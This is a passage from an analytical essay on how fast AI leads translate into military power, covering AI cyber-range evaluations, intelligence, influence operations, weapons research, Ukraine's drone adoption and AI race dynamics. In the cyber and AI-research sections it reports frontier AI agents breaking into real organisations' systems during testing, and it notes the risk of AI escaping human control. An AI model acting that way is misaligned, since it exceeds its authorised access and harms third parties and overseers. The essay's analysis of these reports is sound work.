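Undersea sensor networks, drone fleets and new kinds of units take years to build, so a lead in AI has to last a long time before it can affect them. Other uses of AI have a military or security effect with little change to equipment, doctrine or organisation. The main candidates are cyber operations, intelligence analysis, influence operations, weapons research and AI research itself. If these uses supply enough military power, a state could benefit from a lead of a few months, however slowly the rest of its armed forces changed.

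### Cyber operations

To attack a computer network with AI, a state needs a capable model with its safeguards switched off, computing time, a way onto the network and a small team to choose targets. It can then steal data, disable services or gain hidden access for later. It doesn't have to manufacture anything or change how most of its armed forces work. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said he expected militaries to adopt AI fastest in cyberwarfare, because cyberwarfare takes place in software and logistics don't slow it down.

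In March 2025, Mitre, a director at the research organisation RAND, presented an ambitious version of this idea to a Senate subcommittee. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, all as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He warned that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as an extraordinary ability to find and exploit software flaws.

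The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of the best evidence on AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

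A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In 3 of 10 attempts it also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems that no model had completed before. Because this was an update to an existing model, a team already using Mythos Preview could probably have switched to it with far less work than it takes to add a new supplier to a Pentagon network.

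AISI also estimates how fast these skills are growing by tracking the length of cyber task, in expert working time, that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. However, only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so the estimates are least reliable for the long operations that matter most in real attacks.

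The first simulated networks had weak security, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. Designing, building and securing it took five months, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

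AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even a very small state could afford these running costs.

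The test was easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. The network also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and the models could well do better with more computing power or a human helper.

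OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help.
2. It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when it has only a general goal to work from.

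OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of Astra's hacking ability. The company's experts gave the model a goal and the source code of widely used software, then supervised it for safety without offering hints. After 29 hours, Astra could break out of a web browser and run commands on the computer, but only in a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and within 12 hours could give an ordinary account greater control of the machine.

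*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, reports clearer limits. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest group and made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is hard to reconcile with the "Critical" rating unless OpenAI and Irregular mean different things by "hardened". Astra also scored 52 percent on evasion, about the same as its predecessor's 51. A military attacker often has to stay hidden in a network until the moment of use, so Astra's improvement at breaking in may be less useful than it seems if it is no better at evasion.

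AI agents have also broken into real organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI acknowledges one such case, and *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported attacks by both OpenAI and Anthropic models. Their hacking skills therefore work against at least some targets outside a simulation.

In late 2026 several governments said that attackers were using AI against them. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes attacks on Canada, the European Commission and Britain's welfare and pensions department. Canada discovered a breach of its export permit system on 25 November, took the system offline and restored it three days later. The Commission detected the attack against it on 22 October and had most of the affected applications running again by 19 November. The attacks disrupted civilian services,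 and some information may have been stolen, but no government lost the ability to defend itself.

The attackers also seem to have needed only publicly available software. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) says that those in the Commission case reportedly used ARTEX, an open-source program in which a language model runs attacks largely by itself. Microsoft has seen hackers linked to China and North Korea use it too. Because such tools need little military integration, they help every state that can get them, including states far behind in AI.

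### From a break-in to a military effect

An attacker with no particular target can look for whichever organisation has the weakest security, whereas a military planner may need to disable one air-defence network at a set hour. AISI says that a real attacker would also have to get past a model's safeguards, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace anyone defending the network. A government working closely with an AI company could have the safeguards removed, but the other two obstacles would remain.

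Some military systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Weisiger argues that AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. Someone could still carry an infected device into the building, but the attacker would then need a spy or a careless employee as well as a good model. Air gaps protect only systems that can work in isolation, though. Forces that share data across many sensors and weapons give up some of that protection, so adopting AI widely could create more targets for hackers.

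Past wars also give reason for caution about the effects of cyberattacks. Weisiger points out that cyberattacks have done real damage but have never disabled an adversary's society as people once feared, even in the war in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all of its cyber capabilities.

How much we can infer about AI from this history depends on why the effects were modest. If Russia had too few skilled hackers to attack thousands of targets at once, AI could remove that limit. If people mostly repaired the damage, switched to backups or fought on without the affected systems, better hacking would change less. Both explanations are probably partly right. The history is decent evidence that hacking does not bring easy victory, but it comes entirely from wars in which people had to do most of the hacking themselves.

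### A perishable lead

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, warned American officials in *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025) that they urgently needed to prepare for AI's effects on cybersecurity. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in July 2025, he called the first-mover advantage in this field "significant but perishable".

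Being first is a significant advantage because AI automates both the defence of software and attacks on it. Whoever has this capability first can repair its own systems before others attack them. It can also plant hidden access in an opponent's systems and threaten to use it as a deterrent. Danzig thinks the advantage holds whether attack or defence is stronger in the long run. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, also argues that decisions about research and deployment can shape the long-run balance.

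The advantage fades as rivals adapt. Danzig describes AI as a new form of armament in a contest that will continue. For example, if an attacker holds a stock of secret software flaws and defenders fix 10 percent of those remaining each month, 53 percent still work after six months. But many attacks need several flaws in a row, and an attack that needs three has only a 15 percent chance of still working, if the repairs are independent. If defenders use AI to fix 30 percent a month, that chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

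Repairing a software flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it to get in, so hidden access can outlast the flaw. The leading state can also keep finding new flaws while it stays ahead. Its lead therefore loses value fastest if it stops improving or saves its attacks for a war years later.

Rivals have been catching up fairly quickly. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by six to ten months in 2025 and by less in later tests, though it cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps in ability. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps of the 32-step attack, about as many as AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in April. By then the best American models had moved well ahead again. A country may therefore keep its edge from any one ability for only a few months, even if it gets each new ability first.

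The first country to get the best AI could use it for both cyberattack and cyberdefence, but defence needs far more integration. A few specialists can carry out attacks, while defence requires many organisations to update their systems. The National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. If the leading country repairs its own systems slowly, a rival could soon have similar tools and many vulnerable systems to attack.

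Danzig doubts that the Pentagon will move quickly. He thinks cyber gets too little weight in budget and promotion decisions because it has no separate service to represent it, while the Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force each represent their own kind of warfare. He says the Pentagon knows about AI and now needs "to get out of bed". He also warns against waiting for AGI to solve everything, since he expects AI to improve unevenly and work only as part of a larger system. His argument gives states a good reason to use present AI quickly for cyber defence, but a weaker one to race to AGI.

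### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies collect more images, messages and signals than people can review. AI can sort them, translate them and point analysts to what looks important, as Maven does with possible targets. Agencies need no new weapons or units for this, but they still have to get the model onto classified networks, connect it to the data and decide whether to trust the results.

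Better intelligence can matter a great deal even without any fighting. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence and satellite images showed very clearly what was coming. As Scharre told Rodriguez, the United States declassified some of this intelligence and used it to win over European allies. But knowing about the invasion did not prevent it. AI might also make surprise attacks harder for both sides by spotting forces as they gather. In that case, a lead in intelligence would help the defender more than it would help a state trying to dominate its rivals.

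AI is easiest to trust with work that people can check. An analyst can look at a photograph to see whether it shows a tank, but nobody can check an AI system's estimate that an enemy has a 70 percent chance of attacking next month in the same way. Scharre points out that there is no good training data for surprise attacks and no realistic way to test such a system before a crisis. Any explanation the system gave might not reflect how it reached its estimate.

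The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s with a system called VRYAN, which gathered possible signs of an American surprise attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks and the locations of senior leaders. KGB officers had an incentive to send reports whether or not they had found anything useful, so bad data filled the system. A more capable program would still have depended on the same officers' reports. An agency could have a very good AI analyst within months but take far longer to learn when to rely on it.

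### Influence operations

An intelligence agency or a contractor can run an influence operation with a model, some computing time and a way to reach people, such as social media accounts. It can do so in peacetime, without waiting for the armed forces to change.

Weisiger accepts that AI propaganda can pollute what people read and hear until they distrust even genuine messages. This distrust alone could help an attacker, for example if civilians ignore a real warning or soldiers doubt a real order.

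Getting people to do what the attacker wants is harder. People can change their opinions without acting on them, and Weisiger doubts that any message could make leaders, soldiers or citizens act against their core interests. A foreign government also has to get people's attention while their own government and media contradict it. The effect is likely to be greatest where opinion is closely divided and a small shift matters, such as in an election or an ally's debate about whether to join a war.

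Access to the audience may also matter more here than a lead in AI. China's government controls what its citizens can read online much more tightly than the American government does. China may therefore be able to reach Americans more easily than the United States can reach people in China, even if China's model is worse, and racing to AGI would do little to change that.

### Weapons research

AI can help design weapons before any unit changes how it fights. Research needs expert labour, which AGI could supply in enormous quantities. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that AGI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks, though most of his article is about what would still prevent this.

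Lavelle describes how an idea becomes a weapon. Someone notices a problem on the battlefield and thinks of a solution. Scientists establish that the principle works, engineers design and build prototypes, testers check whether they work, and factories mass-produce them. Skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every stage. Once AI makes it plentiful, laboratories, test ranges, production lines and information from the field become the scarce inputs. An AI system may propose a new material, but somebody still has to make it and measure its properties.

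These physical stages limit how much faster the whole process can become. Suppose a weapon takes 12 years, roughly the average the US government's auditors found for an initial capability, and half of that time goes to thinking and half to building and testing. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project still takes 6.6 years, and even instant thinking would only cut it to six. If building and testing take only a quarter of the original time, the same tenfold speedup could cut the project to 3.9 years. The true shares are unknown and differ between weapons, but faster thinking alone can't make a project shorter than its physical work. AI could also speed up the physical work, for example through better robots, but building those robots would take time too.

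Designers also need to know how a weapon performs when people use it. In the Second World War, pilots reported that early versions of the P-51 Mustang fighter had poor range and performed badly at high altitude. Engineers gave it the Merlin engine, and the plane became a great success. Lavelle argues that an AI designer without such reports would solve the wrong problems. He wants every American ship, aircraft and patrol to send its data home by satellite, which would itself take a lot of integration.

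Software for existing weapons can avoid much of the delay. A better program for guiding drones still needs testing, but it doesn't need a new factory if the drones are already in service. Lavelle therefore recommends building uncrewed vehicles now, so that they are ready when the software improves. This suggests that a country with many drones could gain more from a software advance than a country with a better model but few drones. That could be a problem for the United States, which depends on China for many drone parts.

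Biological weapons could be made without large factories, which is one reason they appear in the fast version of Aschenbrenner's argument. They still need laboratory work, and AI's skill in biological design is uneven. In one test in Astra's system card, OpenAI had the model design DNA sequences that bind strongly to particular proteins. Astra beat an existing free program in about 11 percent of 550 tasks, far below the 90 percent OpenAI had used as an indicative threshold for concern. OpenAI is retiring the test because another computer model scores the designs, so a higher score wouldn't show that they work in reality. The company wants tests based more on laboratory measurements, which fits Lavelle's point that even very good designers depend on physical data.

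### AI research

AI research does not involve the armed forces. Its inputs are computing power, data, researchers and existing AI systems, and its output is better AI. OpenAI tests how well its models can do this research by asking them to find bugs in the company's experiments that took researchers hours or days to fix. It also has them write faster code for its hardware and improve the training of a small language model. These tasks are parts of the research process, so success at them would not show that AI can run the whole process alone.

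If AI does come to run most of the research process, a laboratory's lead in capability could grow while its lead in time stays the same, even if the military has adopted none of its systems. Suppose two laboratories are six months apart, and each works ten times faster once its AI takes over the research. In the six months before its rival reaches that point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. The rival then covers the same ground in six months, so it is still six months behind, but the gap between their systems now equals five years of progress at the old pace.

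This is the most serious of the five exceptions because it strengthens the others. Five years' worth of ordinary progress in hacking could make a difference long before the same advance reached tanks and ships.

Shortages of computing power and real-world data could still slow research, and safety problems can force a pause. After agents in a test compromised another company's systems, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. A government that ignored such warnings would avoid the delay but risk losing control of the systems it was relying on for an advantage. Better AI also gives no direct military power until somebody finds a use for it, such as cyber operations.

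### How much of military power the exceptions cover

The delays in the table are rough judgements about an organisation that already has access to a suitable model.

| Use | Barriers it avoids | Barriers that remain | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Factories, new equipment, retraining most of the force | Access to particular targets, air gaps, detection, patching | Days to months |
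| Intelligence analysis | New weapons and units | Classified networks, poor data, checking warnings of rare events | Months, longer for trust |
| Influence operations | Most military procedures | Reaching an audience, its distrust and its interests | Days to weeks |
| Weapons research | Shortage of scientists and engineers | Laboratories, test ranges, factories, field data, training | Years, less for software in existing weapons |
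| AI research | The armed forces altogether | Computing power, experiments, safety, finding a military use | None, but no direct military effect |

Together these exceptions cover much of how states spy on, disrupt and try to influence one another, but very little of how they destroy armies, control the sea or hold territory, which still takes many weapons and people who know how to use them.

But cyber operations can also make existing forces more effective. If hackers disable an enemy's radars for an hour, a country with a strong air force can take advantage using its current aircraft and crews. The cyberattack has to be carefully coordinated with the air operation and succeed at the right time, but the country doesn't have to rebuild its air force around AI. So states that are already strong, including the United States and China, are probably best placed to benefit from a short AI lead.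 For them, slow integration is a good reason to doubt that AGI would bring quick domination, but it doesn't show that a lead of a few months would be harmless.

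## How war shortens the lag

Most of the measured delays occurred in armed forces at peace, and even the campaign against Iran did not threaten the survival of the United States. An army whose country may not survive has much stronger reasons to change. If danger removes the delays, the 12-year average for a new American weapon is a poor guide to how quickly a state could put AI to use in a war it feared losing. The reply to the race argument would then lose its main premise, that militaries adopt AI slowly.

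Sullivan makes part of this case when he calls military AI "abnormal". He points out that armed forces, unlike companies or hospitals, can buy equipment in secret or try it in the field under "urgent needs" authorisations.

### What changes in wartime

Governments at war find money, waive rules and accept equipment that sometimes fails, and soldiers can tell its makers directly what went wrong. Ukraine has done all of this since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Polish think tank OSW, reports that the 2025 state budget set aside about $18.5 billion for drones made in Ukraine. According to Steckler, the country took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system before 2022 and can now do so in as little as two weeks. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that the defence ministry approved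 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, about six a day.

A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit did not worry about a new system failing: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That is sensible when a drone costs a few hundred dollars and a person flies it from a distance, but it would be reckless with a fighter jet.

The proximity fuze of the Second World War was a tiny radio set that made an anti-aircraft shell explode when it came close to a plane. American scientists took up the work in the summer of 1940, and the cruiser USS Helena first shot down a Japanese plane with the fuze in January 1943. Factories made more than 20 million by the end of the war. Yet the Allies kept the fuze from their ground forces in Europe until December 1944 because they feared that the Germans would find an unexploded one and copy it. A state that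 feared an enemy would capture and copy its best AI model might also keep it from front-line units.

Danger to soldiers does not always shorten the lag. Roadside bombs were already killing American troops in Iraq when Marine commanders there urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005. The Pentagon did little about the request for two years. In May 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles the Pentagon's top procurement priority, and by the end of the year about 1,500 of them were in Iraq. Steckler writes that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of the delays. The war endangered the soldiers but not the country, and the people who controlled the money acted only when Gates made them.

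### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine's experience also suggests that a limited war may not be enough to shorten the lag. Ukrainian forces began using drones in 2014, when the fighting with Russia was confined to the east of the country, and were dropping explosives from them by 2015. Mass production started only after the 2022 invasion. Most of the new drones are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video shown in a headset.

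| Year | All drones | FPV drones only |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000 to 5,000 | 3,000 to 5,000 |
| 2023 | 300,000 or 800,000 | No figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | No figure |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 3 million |
| 2026 | 7 million planned in January, 10 million a year claimed in July | 8 to 9 million planned |

*Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) gives the totals from 2023 to the January 2026 plan. The 2022 total and the lower 2023 figure come from a study that Kabachynskyi cites in the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. Just Security gives the FPV figures for 2022 and 2025, and UA.News gives the plan for 2026. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's July claim and his target of 20 million.

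These numbers can't all be right. The soldier who gave UA.News the FPV plan said Ukraine was making even more bomber and interceptor drones, which would put the total above 16 million. Officials also tend to confuse production capacity with actual output, and they want to impress allies. But even a cautious reading gives growth of several hundredfold in three years. Euromaidan Press cites an estimate that the United States makes only 100,000 combat drones a year.

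Ukraine changed its organisation as well as its equipment. Brigades formed drone assault companies at the start of 2023, and in June 2024, 28 months after the invasion, drones got their own branch of the armed forces. That is extremely fast by American standards, but there were setbacks. OSW reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, underestimated drones at first and blocked plans by the officer behind the new branch. In December 2024, the government introduced certification rules that slowed deliveries to the front. Six months later, it opened an online platform where brigades could order FPV drones directly from approved makers.

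Much of the contact between soldiers and makers goes through Brave1, a government-backed programme that offers inventors grants, orders and trials. By June 2026 it had registered more than 3,600 developments and given out $50 million in grants, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). In July 2025 it opened its "Test in Ukraine" scheme to foreign companies, which can run their own trials or have Brave1 run them and send a report (Desmarais, 2025, *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*). Some of these tests only resemble combat. The first participant, the German manufacturer Diehl, tested a ground robot at a Ukrainian brigade's training ground, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*.

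Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next-Generation Drone Warfare* that by May 2026 hundreds of foreign companies had applied to the scheme and dozens were running tests, some of them on the battlefield. One British start-up, Occam Industries, found that its European-made drones did well in early tests but were poorly suited to the front, so it now puts its software on Ukrainian drones. Sullivan objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences of any failures.

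### How much of this is AI

Ukraine adopted drones much faster than it adopted AI. In 2024 its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The number of AI-enhanced drones has surely grown since. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of units use one model whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres of its flight.

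Those last few hundred metres matter because of jamming. OSW cites one estimate that electronic jamming stopped up to 75 percent of the drones both sides used in 2024. A jammer breaks the radio link between pilot and drone, but a drone that can recognise its target and steer itself no longer needs the link.

CSIS found that such navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. Units that used to send eight or nine drones at a target can often send one or two. These figures are consistent, since one success takes about seven attempts on average at a 15 percent success rate and between one and two at 75 percent. But CSIS relied on interviews with officers and manufacturers, so the percentages are probably practitioners' estimates rather than results from a controlled trial.

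Reaching a target is also easier than destroying it. CSIS cautions that the drones are not very precise and that Ukrainian forces expect them to strike within a "reasonable radius", so a tank may survive the strike. OSW estimated in October 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes still failed to destroy their targets, and that the software could not yet reliably guide a drone to a tank's weak points.

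People still fly the drones and decide what to attack. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective, while CSIS reports that people can learn the autonomous functions in a day or less. AI therefore makes pilots easier to train, but Ukraine still needs them. As late as December 2026, the analyst Rob Lee said that automatic target recognition, which Russia also uses, makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

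Ukraine may have lost ground because it bet on AI. Another way to beat jamming is to steer the drone through a long fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. Ukrainian forces had such drones in 2023 but dropped the idea in favour of AI. Russia first used them in the summer of 2024 and in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine tested its own in March 2025 and delivered the first to its units in April. Russia's success on the battlefield led Ukraine to change course within a year, but Russia had succeeded with an old and simple technology, not better AI.

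The AI in these drones is also very different from a frontier model. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who makes the drone with the 500-metre guidance, told NPR that its AI is nothing like the kind that runs in data centres. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that war speeds up the use of narrow AI, but much weaker evidence that war would quickly turn a lead in AGI into military power.

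### What war does not speed up

Steckler concludes that most, but not all, of the barriers to adoption would fall if the United States were in a total war with an equal such as China. Political resistance would be among the first to fall. Bureaucracy would speed up too, as it did when the government set up the War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor. Officers would cling to familiar systems for a while and then give them up.

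Factories would be the hardest problem. The United States can't make some drone parts at all, and changing that would take years of investment, even in an emergency. Ukraine avoided this problem by buying from China, which a country at war with China couldn't do. In 2024, 98 percent of the lightest drones Ukraine imported came from China. About 90 percent of the fibre-optic cable on the market also comes from there.

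Armies need time to adopt even a finished weapon. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine should get F-16 fighters, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, 15 months after the decision. Ukraine then needed several more months, and had some crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently and effectively. The F-16 had been in service for more than 40 years, so none of the delay came from inventing or testing it. Ukraine was fighting for its survival, but it depended on suppliers that were at peace, which can slow adoption even when the need is urgent.

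Haste can also leave soldiers with bad equipment. The American military rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where marines had to rely on it even though it was very likely to jam. In the Second World War, the United States put the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing it, and lost more of the planes to engine trouble than to the enemy. An army that rushed an unreliable AI system into battle could likewise be using it long before it was much help.

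Steckler worries more that change will come too late. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to begin serious work on a new counterinsurgency doctrine. He expects what American forces have built and trained with before a war to matter far more than what they can improvise during it.

### Learning from other people's wars

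War can speed up a great power's adoption of military AI even when that power isn't fighting. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for the great powers' military AI. They include the war in Ukraine because their definition covers wars between a great power and a weaker state. They write that combat there has cut development time from years to months, and that both sides have improved their targeting, autonomy and jamming under conditions no test range can reproduce. By September 2024, for example, Ukraine's Avengers software was marking about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage.

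Lessons from the war in Ukraine spread to other countries. Kempkey and colleagues describe a learning community of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which trade battlefield experience and develop systems together. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build attack drones in Russia. The West learns from Ukraine in much the same way. Britain has signed an agreement to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026), and the Pentagon has ordered 1,320 Ukrainian attack drones.

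Kempkey and colleagues consider it "close to certain" that these wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are far less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely. Cheap drones could make war less likely if they mainly help the defender. Much of the spending on autonomous systems may also be modernisation that would have happened anyway.

Countries outside the war have so far been slow to learn from it. Ukrainian makers often update their drones every three months, but Kohanets reports that Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, could name only one Western company ready to work at that pace. After four years of watching the war, the Pentagon still orders only about a thousand Ukrainian drones at a time, fewer than Ukraine uses in a few hours. China may have learned more, since its companies supply so many of the parts, but there is little public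 evidence of how its army has used the lessons.

Countries that are behind in AI also learn from these wars. Russia has no model that matches the best American ones, but it has years of practice using drones against an enemy that jams them. If practice in war shortens the lag, the state that leads in AI research may not be the one whose military integrates AI fastest.

### Latent power

If a threat shortens the lag, a state whose armed forces barely use its AI can still be more powerful than it looks, because a crisis could make them use it. Japan is in a similar position with nuclear weapons. It has no bomb, but it has a large nuclear industry and a stock of plutonium, and most experts think it could build one fairly quickly. Its neighbours have to take this into account. Supporters of racing to AGI can argue that a lead in AI works the same way, so slow adoption in peacetime proves very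 little.

This is a good objection, but AI is harder to turn into battlefield power than the bomb. A bomb requires little change in the rest of the armed forces, while AI would require a country to build factories, train tens of thousands of people and reorganise its units, as Ukraine did. Even with governments pushing hard, the new weapons and forces in the cases above mostly took between eight months and two and a half years to arrive in useful numbers. Cyberattack is closer to the bomb because it requires fewer of these changes.

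The leader's advantage then depends heavily on how long the war lasts. Suppose AI would otherwise take ten years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of a force, and danger cuts that to three. On the simple model of spread used earlier, an eight-month lead would then produce a gap of up to 24 percentage points instead of 7. But if the leader has reached 10 percent when the war begins, and the follower is eight months behind on the same curve, the gap is about 6 points on the first day and 8 after three months, and it reaches 24 only after 22 months.

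In a short war, both sides fight largely with what they had at the start. AI that the leader has in its laboratories but not in its units makes little difference, except in cyber operations and other uses that need little integration. A war that lasts for years, or a crisis with a long warning, would give the leader time to get that AI into its units.

A long war also gives the follower time to catch up. CSIS reports that each side in Ukraine can copy the other's hardware within weeks, though encrypted AI software takes much longer. A four-to-eight-month lead in AI could disappear well before the end of a three-year war, unless the leader kept improving its models faster than its rival did. The follower has latent power too, because a state that is not far behind can also mobilise AI in a crisis. Latent power is therefore a strong reason to stay close to the frontier, but a weaker reason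 to race to reach AGI first.

Nobody has mobilised for war with AGI, which weakens this defence of the reply. Ukraine's engineers and officers did the designing, planning and teaching themselves. If AGI could do most of that work, the state that had it might get its forces ready in months while its rival took years, and a lead in developing AGI would matter much more in a long crisis. That state would still need batteries and rare earth minerals for its drones, and the United States now relies on China for both.

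## Racing on expectations of future advantage

Governments prepare for wars they may have to fight in ten or twenty years, so a state can have a reason to race even if AI does nothing for its armed forces today. A leader who fears that a rival will be dominant in 2040 won't be much reassured to learn that the rival can't be dominant by 2030. Slow integration weakens this reason for racing only if it changes what leaders expect.

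### The security dilemma

A state can help start such a race without wanting to dominate anyone. Suppose the United States builds data centres so that AI can find and repair flaws in American networks. The same computers and models could also find flaws in Chinese networks. Chinese officials can't be sure how a future president would use them, so they build more data centres of their own, and American officials take this as a sign of hostile plans. This is a security dilemma, and it can arise before either army has fielded any AI.

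AI makes the dilemma worse because its capabilities are harder to measure than missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that tests of these capabilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore draw opposite conclusions about which is ahead. Rendall et al. warn that a racing state may lose the race, set off a war, or help to create an AI that escapes human control.

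In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 if it races alone, and each state gets 3 if neither races. If slow integration reduced the payoff for racing alone to 2.5, a state's best choice would depend on what it expected its rival to do. It would do better not to race if it expected its rival not to, since it would get 3 instead of 2.5. But if it expected its rival to race, it would still do better by racing too, since it would get 2 instead of 0.

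Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, in which either both sides race or neither does, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these numbers, a state should race if it thinks its rival is more than 20 percent likely to race. If slow integration also gives the loser time to recover, raising its payoff from 0 to 1, the threshold rises to 33 percent. Judging from these invented numbers, slow integration seems to make restraint possible but still risky.

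### How little delay discounts

People usually value a benefit less if they have to wait for it. At a yearly discount rate r, a benefit that arrives in n years is worth 1/(1 + r)^n times as much as the same benefit today. The table shows how much of its value the benefit loses.

| Wait | Loss at 3% a year | Loss at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14% | 38% |
| 10 years | 26% | 61% |
| 20 years | 45% | 85% |

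Suppose a state would give up 20 units of value today by racing, and racing would prevent a defeat that would lose it 100 units. If the defeat would come in five years, preventing it is worth 86 today at the lower discount rate and 62 at the higher one, so the state should race. If the defeat would come in 20 years, the state should still race at the lower rate but not at the higher one, where preventing the defeat is worth only 15.

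Governments' discount rates are hard to determine. A president who leaves office in two years may care little about 2040, while the armed forces plan ships and aircraft decades ahead. Either way, a five-year delay does little by itself to discourage racing. Slow integration matters more if it also shrinks the advantage, gives rivals time to respond, or makes power shift gradually.

### The commitment problem

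The political scientist James Fearon explained in a 1995 article how gradual shifts of power can lead to war. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is normally a peaceful division that both would prefer. States may still fail to agree on it if one of them is growing stronger. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong. The declining state foresees this and may attack before its position worsens.

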